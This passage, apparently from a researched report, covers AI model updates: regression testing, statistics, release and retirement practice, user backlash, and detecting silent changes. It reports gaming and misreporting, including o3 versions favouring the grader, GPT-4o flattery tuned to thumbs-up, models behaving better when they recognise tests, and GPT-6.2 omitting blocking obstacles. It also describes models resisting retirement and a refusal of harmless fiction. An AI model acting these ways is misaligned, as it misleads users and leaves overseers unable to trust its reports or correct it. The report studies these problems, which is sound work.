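The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Højmark and colleagues found the same tendency in trivial matters, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader and less with users or OpenAI's leadership. But of the four tests they examined most closely, two showed a clear increase in this tendency and two gave mixed results.

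These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the released model may behave differently. The results still show a weakness of testing, since a model that keeps its promises because it expects a grader to reward honesty will pass an honesty test, but may stop being honest when it expects a different reward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o caused the best-documented regression in a widely used chatbot. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

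OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It thought the reactions probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory worsen flattery in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The restaurant example shows how changes that seem harmless when tested separately can be harmful together. The reward model scored the cautious answer 1.2 points higher than the flattering one. Suppose three changes each shift the balance by 0.5 points towards flattery. The cautious answer still leads by 0.7 points after any one change, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.3 points, and training now makes the model more flattering.

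OpenAI did test the combined model as well:

| Test | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's own experts | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and in line with the Model Spec | Some testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus questions about suicide and health | No problem reported |
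| A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these tests measured flattery, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and had separate research on emotional reliance. Nobody explicitly reported flattery as a problem, and some expert testers were more worried about the change in tone and style.

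The A/B test was also poorly suited to finding this fault because it counted thumbs-up reactions, which the update had trained the model to earn. A more flattering model could therefore do well in the test because of its flattery.

OpenAI released the update because it did well in automated evaluations and A/B tests, despite the unease of a few testers, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison considered it the biggest mistake of the episode. The choice was harder at the time than it looks now. The testers' description, "slightly off", did not specify what was wrong or how serious it was, and a developer that blocked every update over such a remark would release very few. OpenAI could have done better by asking the testers for examples and turning these into a test. A few hundred conversations in which users propose bad plans might have been enough to expose the flattery.

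Events moved quickly after the release:

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Saturday and Sunday, 26–27 April | Monitored early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was not acceptable |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | Started the rollback, which took about 24 hours |
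| Tuesday 29 April | Confirmed the rollback in its release notes |
| Friday 2 May | Published a detailed explanation |

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and much shorter explanation, reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Besides praising users excessively, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognised this as a risk to mental health and admitted that it had not paid enough attention to how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

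In its two explanations, OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems such as deception, made-up facts and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good.
- It would add tests for flattery to its release process and improve its tests of whether models follow the Model Spec.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
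- Volunteers would be able to try some updates before everyone else.
- Training would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and users would get a choice of default personalities.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI has only partly kept the last promise. In June 2025, it warned that an update to ChatGPT's voice mode could slightly reduce audio quality. But its release notes for the February, March and May 2026 updates to the everyday model do not mention any known faults. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it has kept the promise about blocking releases, because it doesn't normally announce the updates it rejects.

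### Two later cases

Automated monitoring caught the next regression, in an o4-mini snapshot that OpenAI withdrew in June 2025 after less than a week. OpenAI meant the snapshot to improve the length of the model's responses, but it led to more content flags, which filters put on possibly harmful text. OpenAI did not say what the flagged text contained.

The monitoring tools could count flags as soon as people started using the snapshot, whereas in April OpenAI had no count of flattering answers. The o4-mini case also shows that faults that appear after an update may be unrelated to its purpose. A developer that tested only the length of the new responses would have found nothing wrong.

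OpenAI released the GPT-6.2 models with a known regression. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding tool.

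This was a reasonable compromise if the new models were better overall, but it left the weights unchanged. A business that uses the same models in its software would have to know about the fault and write similar instructions of its own.

### How many prompts a test needs

Testers usually look for a regression by giving the old and new versions the same prompts and comparing how often each fails. Suppose the old version agrees with a false claim in 5% of cases and the new one in 7%. With only 100 prompts, that would be 5 failures against 7, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

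By convention, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Statisticians call the first figure the test's power and the second its significance level. To meet both standards, the true difference has to be at least 2.8 times its standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the measured difference. If p and q are the two failure rates, each version needs this many prompts:

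n = 2.8² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

For 5% and 7%, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,207

So the developer needs about 2,200 prompts per version. Smaller differences require many more:

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 5% | 7% | about 2,200 |
| 5% | 6% | about 8,100 |
| 0.4% | 0.9% | about 4,000 |

The formula assumes that every prompt is independent. Developers often save effort by writing several paraphrases of each question, but a model that fails on one paraphrase is likely to fail on the others. In Kaplan's experiments, this multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, so a test that needed 2,200 independent prompts would need as many as 6,600. Comparing the two versions prompt by prompt, rather than only by their overall rates, can reduce the number needed.

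False alarms become a problem when a developer runs many tests. If it runs 200 tests on two identical models, about 10 will show a significant difference by chance. The developer can check suspicious results by repeating those tests with new prompts. Kaplan did this after a small first experiment in which one kind of behaviour had worsened by about 18 percentage points. With new questions it worsened by 12 points, so the effect was real but smaller than it first appeared.

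### Kaplan's measuring instrument

Many published tests report a change in a failure rate without saying how large a change could occur by chance. Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, designed a set of tests that can be checked in the same way as a laboratory scale. It contains three groups of questions:

- Thirty questions test whether the model turns down money, access or influence that it doesn't need for its task. Kaplan calls this self-interest.
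- Thirty more test whether it accepts being stopped or modified.
- Thirty-five harmful requests test whether it refuses.

Each question in the first two groups has six paraphrases. A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, sorts the answers into aligned and not aligned.

The first check is a null test, which compares a model with itself. Each version answers every question twice, and since nothing changes between rounds, any difference is noise. On self-interest, a typical difference was about 3 percentage points. Only 2 of 40 comparisons looked significant, about as many as chance would produce. Most of the noise came from randomness in the tested models, and only 2–16% came from the grader, the model that sorted the answers. Adding questions would therefore improve the test much more than using a better grader.

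A scale also has to give the right reading for a known weight. Kaplan created known amounts of bad behaviour by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 answers to medical questions, a varying share of which were subtly harmful. The comparison was with the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers. This separated the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning as such. The table shows the change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points:

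| Harmful share of the training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model seemed unaffected until 90% of its training data was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got progressively worse as the harmful share rose. Its internal activity also changed steadily, which suggests that the training had affected the model all along and that reasoning kept the effect out of its answers.

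Even a few sentences of reasoning reduced the drop. In a separate experiment at the 75% level, the drop was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning. Kaplan considered whether the model was reasoning its way to a bad answer and then hiding it, but the written reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers. One possible explanation for the smaller drop is that the harmful examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning lets the original safety training take effect again.

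A developer that shortens a model's reasoning time, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026, could therefore expose a fault already in the weights. Kaplan recommends testing every reasoning model with reasoning both on and off.

An overall score can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour. In the first, smaller experiment, self-interest fell by 18 points, while the average over seven kinds of behaviour fell by 2.6, which was within the noise. Comparisons should also run on the same servers, because results for the unmodified model varied by up to 3 points between servers.

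Kaplan tested two small open models and deliberately caused the faults. Nobody has yet shown that reasoning hides faults equally well in a model the size of GPT-6, or after an ordinary update. The smallest change the instrument can detect is about 3 points in a model that gives aligned answers 95% of the time, and about 6.5 to 11 points in models that start lower. The self-interest test could easily miss an increase in failures from 5% to 7%.

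### What tests miss

A test can find only the faults it covers. After investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said it had received no warning of misalignment this severe from its pre-release audits. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve without going beyond its permitted targets. OpenAI also added its test for flattery after an incident.

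Rare faults are easy to miss even when a test covers them. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000 prompts of a certain kind, a test with 2,200 such prompts has an 80% chance of finding no dangerous answers. A service with hundreds of millions of users could still produce many of them every day.

Other faults appear only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an attempt to repair a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. But when the same eight questions followed a system prompt about coding, a substantial share of its answers to two of them were still misaligned. The prompt's resemblance to the insecure code data was enough to bring the old behaviour back. After repairing a fault,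 a developer should therefore test the model in the setting where the fault arose, as well as in ordinary chat.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Transformer, a news site about AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned this in its written reasoning much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports more signs of this recognition in the newer model.

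This is a particular problem when comparing versions. Suppose two versions both misbehave in 10% of tasks that they take to be real and in 2% of tasks that they recognise as tests. If the old version recognises 20% of the tests, its measured rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%. If the new version recognises 60%, its measured rate is 5.2%. The new version looks much better, but it would misbehave just as often as the old one in real use.

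Some evidence suggests that recognizing a test often makes little difference to how a model behaves. Kaplan's questions were rated 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like tests, but the most test-like ones did not show smaller changes than the others. Kaplan also cites a 2026 study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Both results come from models that had no obvious reason to hide anything, so they do not rule out deliberate concealment.

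A developer can reduce the problem by testing with real work. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own staff's Codex tasks. Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also repeated jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, that had worked in earlier rounds of testing. Real tasks are harder for a model to recognise as tests, though a simulation may still contain clues such as files that don't respond normally. These tasks also reflect how OpenAI's programmers use a model, so they provide little evidence of how it would answer a lonely teenager or someone about to spend their savings on a restaurant.

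## Releasing an update and handling users' objections

An update can pass every test and still go wrong once people use it. It can also work as intended and upset people who preferred the old model. Developers reduce both risks by releasing the new version in steps and withdrawing the old one slowly.

### The steps of a release

| Step | What the developer does | What it protects against | Main weakness |
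|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial | Gives a few users the new version and compares them with the rest | Faults that earlier tests missed | Too few conversations to reveal rare faults |
| Gradual rollout | Raises the share of users in stages | A bad update reaching everyone at once | Slow-building harm may show up only after the last stage |
| Notice | Announces when the old version will go | Interrupted work and sudden loss | An urgent safety fix can't wait for it |
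| Overlap | Lets users choose between old and new | A new version that fails at a task someone depends on | Serving both takes computing capacity, and the old version's faults stay in use |
| Retirement | Withdraws the old version | The cost and risk of maintaining many models | Some people lose a model they relied on |

A small trial can miss rare faults, just as a small test can, but a large service can run a very large trial. ChatGPT had a billion weekly users in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026). If 1% of them had five conversations each with a new version, and it gave a dangerous answer in one of every 100,000 conversations, the trial would produce about 500 dangerous answers, which OpenAI would still have to find among 50 million conversations.

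A gradual rollout limits the harm an update can do while the developer is still learning how it behaves. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, and it went out to everyone in about a day. If OpenAI had paused the rollout at 5% of users over the following weekend, the update would have reached at most 25 million of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users.

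OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models more slowly. It spent several weeks attacking its own safeguards and began a limited preview on 26 June 2026, as OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes. Paying users got Sol on 9 July, and free users got the smaller Luna on 6 August, almost six weeks after the preview began. Caution inside the company was one reason for the staggered release, but Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the US government had also requested it.

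Businesses often need a longer overlap between old and new models than individuals do because they have built procedures around the old one. Administrators of company and university workspaces can switch on older ChatGPT models for a limited time while they adapt, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. It had advertised the new model in advance but gave people no period in which they could use both models. Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) recounts that thousands protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Some had lost a tool they worked with every day, and others wrote as if a friend had died. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) contrasts this reaction with earlier version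 changes, when people mostly argued about performance and price.

Within days OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying users. "ok, we hear you all on 4o," Sam Altman wrote on Reddit. Fortune (2026) reports that the company would decide when to retire the model by watching how many people used it. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

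OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 15 days after announcing the retirement on 29 January. OpenAI (2026) said it had earlier brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It now considered the newer models good enough in these respects, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using it until 3 April in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task).

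If 400 million people used ChatGPT on a given day, the 0.1% who chose GPT-4o would be 400,000 people. Free users could not choose it, so the share was higher among those who could. If one user in 20 had a paid plan, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. People also had to select the model themselves, and some who preferred it may not have bothered. Even so, the figure is good evidence that the great majority of users had switched to other models.

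The protests continued, and in October 2026 the campaign was trending on X again, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). One supporter had just proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, without the training data or methods, so that people could run the model themselves and OpenAI would not have to serve it. But OpenAI could never withdraw published weights, and users could run them without its filters. Other supporters tried to rebuild their GPT-4o through the API, where most versions were still available. OpenAI scheduled the oldest one, from May 2024, for shutdown on 23 October.

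### Notice periods since then

OpenAI has given different amounts of notice for different models in ChatGPT:

| Model | Announcement | Retirement from ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | 7 Aug 2025 | 7 Aug 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o, final retirement | 29 Jan 2026 | 13 Feb 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 Jun 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 Aug 2026 | 90 days |
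| GPT-5.6 Sol | By 24 Nov 2026 | 23 Dec 2026 (planned) | About a month |

GPT-4o had the most devoted users but got the shortest notice of the four final retirements. In OpenAI's defence, those users had known since August that the company was monitoring GPT-4o's use with retirement in mind. OpenAI announced the retirement dates for GPT-4.5 and o3 on the same day, but did not explain why one model's notice was three times as long as the other's.

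OpenAI gave users a month's notice that it would retire GPT-5.6, but some still protested. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans of the model consider its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) also describes protests on X. Notice gives people time to prepare, but it does little to address the objection that the new model is worse.

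### Anthropic's commitments on retired models

Before retiring a model, Anthropic emails affected API customers and recommends a replacement. It retires models to free capacity for new ones, and its *Model deprecations* acknowledges the downsides for users who value a particular model and for researchers who need it for comparisons. One explanation for the retirements, given in *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, is that the cost of serving models to the public grows roughly in proportion to their number. A commenter asked how OpenAI could then offer about a hundred in its API.

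In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to write a report on each retired model and to interview the model about its retirement. *Anthropic Model Depreciation Process* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes the results of a trial run with Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers about its retirement were mostly neutral, but they included a request that Anthropic give more support to users who had come to value a specific model.

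Storing weights is cheap and would let Anthropic bring a model back one day, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use the model next week. Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users, partly because of demand.

Some people object to retirement on the models' behalf. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) argues that many older Claude models express a strong aversion to being retired, and that disregarding this could make later models less aligned. Newer models express less aversion, but Starlight suspects that they have merely adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer.

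### Experiments on companions that change

The most detailed research on users' reactions is about Replika, an app that gives each user an AI companion. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered its developer to stop processing Italians' data because of risks to minors. The developer then removed erotic roleplay for all users without warning, and companions that had flirted with their users the day before now answered "let's change the subject".

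*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from the weeks before and after the change. Posts rose from 93 to 374 a day, and the share that software classified as negative rose from about 25% to 38%. Mentions of mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts, and posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. Negativity did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update, so this change was probably the cause, rather than the season or updates in general.

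The automatic classification was rough. De Freitas and colleagues read 100 of the posts labelled as sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to the complete loss of the companion.

They also ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Some read that their companion had become cold and rejected them, and others that it had stayed the same. Half of each group read that they could go back to the earlier version. The table shows how much they expected to mourn, on a scale up to 100:

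| | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion colder | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option helped people whose companion had become colder, but they still expected to mourn far more than people whose companion had not changed. It made things slightly worse for the others, perhaps because it led them to suspect a hidden change. In another experiment, even an improvement in language skills raised expected mourning from 13.9 to 21.4. All these people were imagining an update, so the numbers are more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting how much anyone would grieve.

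*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a larger study by De Freitas's team, published in September 2026. The study covered 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates, Replika's in 2023 and the launch of GPT-5. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. About 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed the loss of an attachment also mentioned mental health.

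The Replika figure before the update, 13%, is about half of what the team's earlier numbers imply, so the size of the rise seems to depend on how the researchers select and classify posts. The rise for ChatGPT also combines several grievances, since users might have been angry about GPT-5's manner, its mistakes or the removal of the old model.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether hoping to get a companion back helps people. The experiment suggests that a way back reduces distress. But *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that people's reactions depend on how final they think the loss is. According to *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a summary of that work, people who think they can reverse the loss may get stuck trying to restore the old personality. A developer that brings a model back for a few months could comfort its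 users at first but prolong their distress later. Giving a clear end date from the start would reduce that risk.

### Who joined the GPT-4o protests

Lai collected 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read all of them. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both.

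Loss of choice was a separate grievance. Of the posts that mentioned it, 28% used the language of rights and consent, compared with 15% of other posts. Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", the share was 52%. Posts about lost choice were not clearly more likely to express grief. This suggests that keeping the old model selectable might have prevented some of the anger but less of the grief. The evidence is weak, though, because a person who writes about being forced is already close to writing about rights.

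The posts came from only 381 accounts, which wrote almost four each. Lai also searched for a hashtag that calls for keeping GPT-4o, so the study can show the protesters' reasons but not how many users shared them.

The protesters' central complaint, that the newer models were "cold" and "soulless", may also have been partly mistaken. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several GPT generations, found that empathy had not declined. The protesters may have noticed a real change but misidentified it.

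### Complaints about newer Claude models

Anthropic's users complained in 2026 as well, often about lectures and refusals. Grush (2026), in *I used to love Claude*, describes asking for help with a short story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on religious claims. Claude refused, even after Grush explained several times that it was fiction. Grush then repeated the prompts in a new conversation with Sonnet 5, which wrote the scenario without objecting.

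That second attempt matters because the same weights can give different answers to the same prompt. A user who is refused soon after an update may blame the update, even if the old model would also have refused one time in ten. Grush reported more trouble with Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 than with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but based this on everyday use rather than repeated tests.

A reader poll beside the article got 168 votes. 36% of voters agreed that Claude had become far too preachy, 14% had run into the problem once or twice, and 39% had not had any problems. Readers of an article about Claude getting worse are not a random sample, so the poll can't show how common the problem was among Claude's users.

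Online complaints can make a popular update look unpopular. If 90% of users like an update, but the 10% who dislike it are 20 times as likely to post, 69% of the posts will be negative. Complaints can also understate how many users dislike an update, because some leave the service without posting about it.

Reactions also change with time. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about chatbots, describes a backlash after releases followed by a recovery. For GPT-5, changes in reactions over about the first nine days correlated strongly (0.78) with those over the full period. A developer can therefore learn a good deal in the first two weeks, but the initial anger may not last.

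A developer can find out how many people object by surveying a random sample or by showing users answers from both versions without saying which is which. Neither method measures how badly a change affects the few people who mind most. Complaints are useful for that, especially when they include the conversation.

### Do objections slow updates down?

Objections have delayed retirements. After users protested, GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for about six months longer than OpenAI had planned. But the objections did not delay updates to the default model, which OpenAI changed six times between GPT-5's launch and GPT-4o's retirement.

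Complaints probably made some changes come sooner. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a warmer personality on 15 August 2025, eight days after its launch, the shortest gap in the series of changes to the everyday model. OpenAI may have already planned some of that work, but the timing fits a quick response to people who found GPT-5 cold.

There is better evidence that user feedback affected how new models behave than that it affected when they were released. OpenAI wrote that feedback about GPT-4o "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In January 2026 it also promised to reduce needless refusals and preachy answers, and 33 days later it released GPT-5.3 Instant, which gave fewer caveats. OpenAI might have released these models on the same dates without the feedback.

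In the simple model of timing, users' objections could lengthen or shorten the best interval between updates. Expected protests raise C, the cost of an update, which favours longer intervals, while complaints about current behaviour raise a, the rate at which losses grow, which favours shorter ones. If C and a both doubled, the best interval would stay the same. Keeping the old version available reduces how much protests add to C, so it can help a developer update more often, provided the developer can afford to serve both versions.

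Selectable personalities have a similar effect. OpenAI cited ChatGPT's style and warmth settings, which it added partly in response to the protests, as one reason it could now retire GPT-4o. These settings can make a new model sound warmer, but they won't restore other things people valued, such as the old model's judgement about a story or its willingness to discuss a topic.

### Should developers give users what they want?

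The disagreement is sharpest when users want the behaviour that safety staff want to remove. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that GPT-4o had a reputation for pleasing people, and some of its warmth may have been hard to separate from flattery. OpenAI did not, however, give safety as its reason for retiring the model.

Developers have good reasons to listen to users' objections. Users often notice faults that tests miss, such as refusals to help with harmless fiction. OpenAI has endorsed "treating adults like adults", and someone who enjoys a warm chatbot may reasonably resent a company deciding that it is bad for them. Taking the chatbot away can also do harm. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself and can make people more resilient, but that it leaves them vulnerable to the company's decisions.

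However, people can enjoy flattery that harms them, so wanting a behaviour doesn't show that it is good for them. One researcher cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* also warned that a model built to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, strong protests may partly reflect how well the model creates attachment, which is what worries safety staff.

The users most attached to a model may be at risk whether its developer removes it or keeps it. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), users who described their chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to express poor mental health after the Replika and GPT-5 updates. This is a reason to remove a model carefully, but also a reason not to let more people become dependent on it.

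It therefore makes sense for developers to give way to users' objections about tone, and often about timing, but not about behaviour they have good evidence is dangerous. If a model encourages delusions, its developer should fix that at once and explain the change afterwards. If people miss an old model's jokes, keeping it available for a few more months uses some computing capacity and does little harm.

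On 24 March 2023, seven weeks after removing erotic roleplay, Replika's company compromised by letting people who had joined before 1 February return to their original companions. Newer users could not form the same kind of attachment to theirs. The company had also strengthened its age checks, but these changes did not satisfy the Italian authorities, who fined it €5 million in 2025.

OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations was another compromise. According to a post cited in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of an emotional chat. People could keep GPT-4o for ordinary conversations, but those who used it mainly for emotional support lost it in the conversations they valued most. Routing can also feel like a broken promise to anyone who has chosen a model by name. "I pick the model I want and it ignores me," one Reddit user complained.

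## Checking from outside whether a model has changed

People who suspect a model has changed usually can't inspect its weights, so they can only send it the same text at different times and compare the responses. Models often answer the same question differently even when they haven't changed, so a check has to separate real changes from ordinary variation. Even a real change may come from a new system prompt or a server fault rather than retraining.

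### The GPT-4 comparison of 2023

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks. The share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had mistaken changed behaviour for lost ability. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test marked these responses as failures even if the code was correct. The test of identifying prime numbers used only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. The March version tended to answer "prime" and the June version "not prime", so a change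 in the model's usual answer looked like a collapse in mathematical skill.

The researchers later added numbers that were not prime, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. The objection therefore explains much of the original result but perhaps not all of it. A change of habit can also cause trouble, because a program that ran GPT-4's code automatically would have stopped working when the formatting marks appeared, even if the code itself was good.

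*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the study compared two openly different versions. The study therefore shows how much an update can change a model, not that OpenAI secretly changed a fixed version. It is sometimes cited as evidence of silent updates anyway. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), for example, describes the drop in working code as happening "without any version change".

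The study also measured how often a version disagreed with itself when asked again. According to Kaplan, the two rates were 2.8% and 7.0%, so a difference of a few percent between versions could have been noise.

### How log-probability tracking works

Comparing full answers takes many questions, because each answer is only one of many the model could have written. Some APIs also return the probabilities used to choose each token (a word or part of a word). Chauvin and colleagues use these probabilities to check for changes with extremely short requests.

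The probabilities come as natural logarithms, known as log probabilities. A token with a 50% chance of being chosen has a log probability of about −0.69, and less likely tokens have lower values. The method has five steps:

1. Send the model a single letter, "x", and ask for one token in response.
2. Record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Most APIs that offer this return between 5 and 20 of them.
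3. Repeat the request several times, and later collect a second set in the same way.
4. Calculate each token's average log probability in each set.
5. Take the difference between the two averages for every token, ignore the sign, and average these differences. The result is the distance between the sets.

If a token is missing from one response, the method gives it the lowest log probability in that response, since its true value can't be higher. An invented example with three tokens shows the calculation:

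| Possible first token | Average before | Average after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.50 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| "It" | −1.20 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| "X" | −2.50 | −2.80 | 0.30 |

The distance is (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.20. By itself, this doesn't show that the model has changed, because the log probabilities of an unchanged model also fluctuate. Servers process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests slightly affects the calculations.

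A permutation test shows whether the distance is larger than such fluctuations would produce. Suppose each set contains ten responses. The tester mixes all twenty, splits them at random into two groups of ten, recalculates the distance, and repeats this 1,000 times. Suppose only three of these splits have a distance of 0.20 or more. If the model had not changed, the original split would be no different from a random one, and a distance this large would occur only about 0.3% of the time, so the tester can reasonably conclude that something changed.

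The one-letter prompt "x" can reveal a change in something as unrelated as how a model responds to distress, because retraining usually adjusts weights throughout the model. This slightly shifts its probabilities even for unrelated text. Longer prompts worked only slightly better than "x".

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. Changes made with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and alters the model much less, were harder to detect. After one training step on a small Qwen model, the LoRA change was about 3,000 times smaller than the change from ordinary fine-tuning.

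### What tracking found in live services

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 API endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. An endpoint here is one model as served by one provider. They did not follow every endpoint for the whole period, and the total came to 42.8 years of observation. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year:

| Provider | Suspected changes | Years of observation | Changes per year | Endpoints |
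|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 13.0 | 0.8 | 71 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 14 |
| Nebius | 7 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 36 |
| Lambda | 6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 18 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4 |
| xAI | 1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 14 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 6.9 | 0 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Published weights don't change, but the companies that host such a model can compress it, replace the software that runs it or move it to other hardware. Most of the monitored endpoints also served open models, so part of the imbalance reflects what the researchers chose to monitor. Azure, xAI and OpenAI together had about 0.3 changes per endpoint per year, compared with about 1.1 for the other providers.

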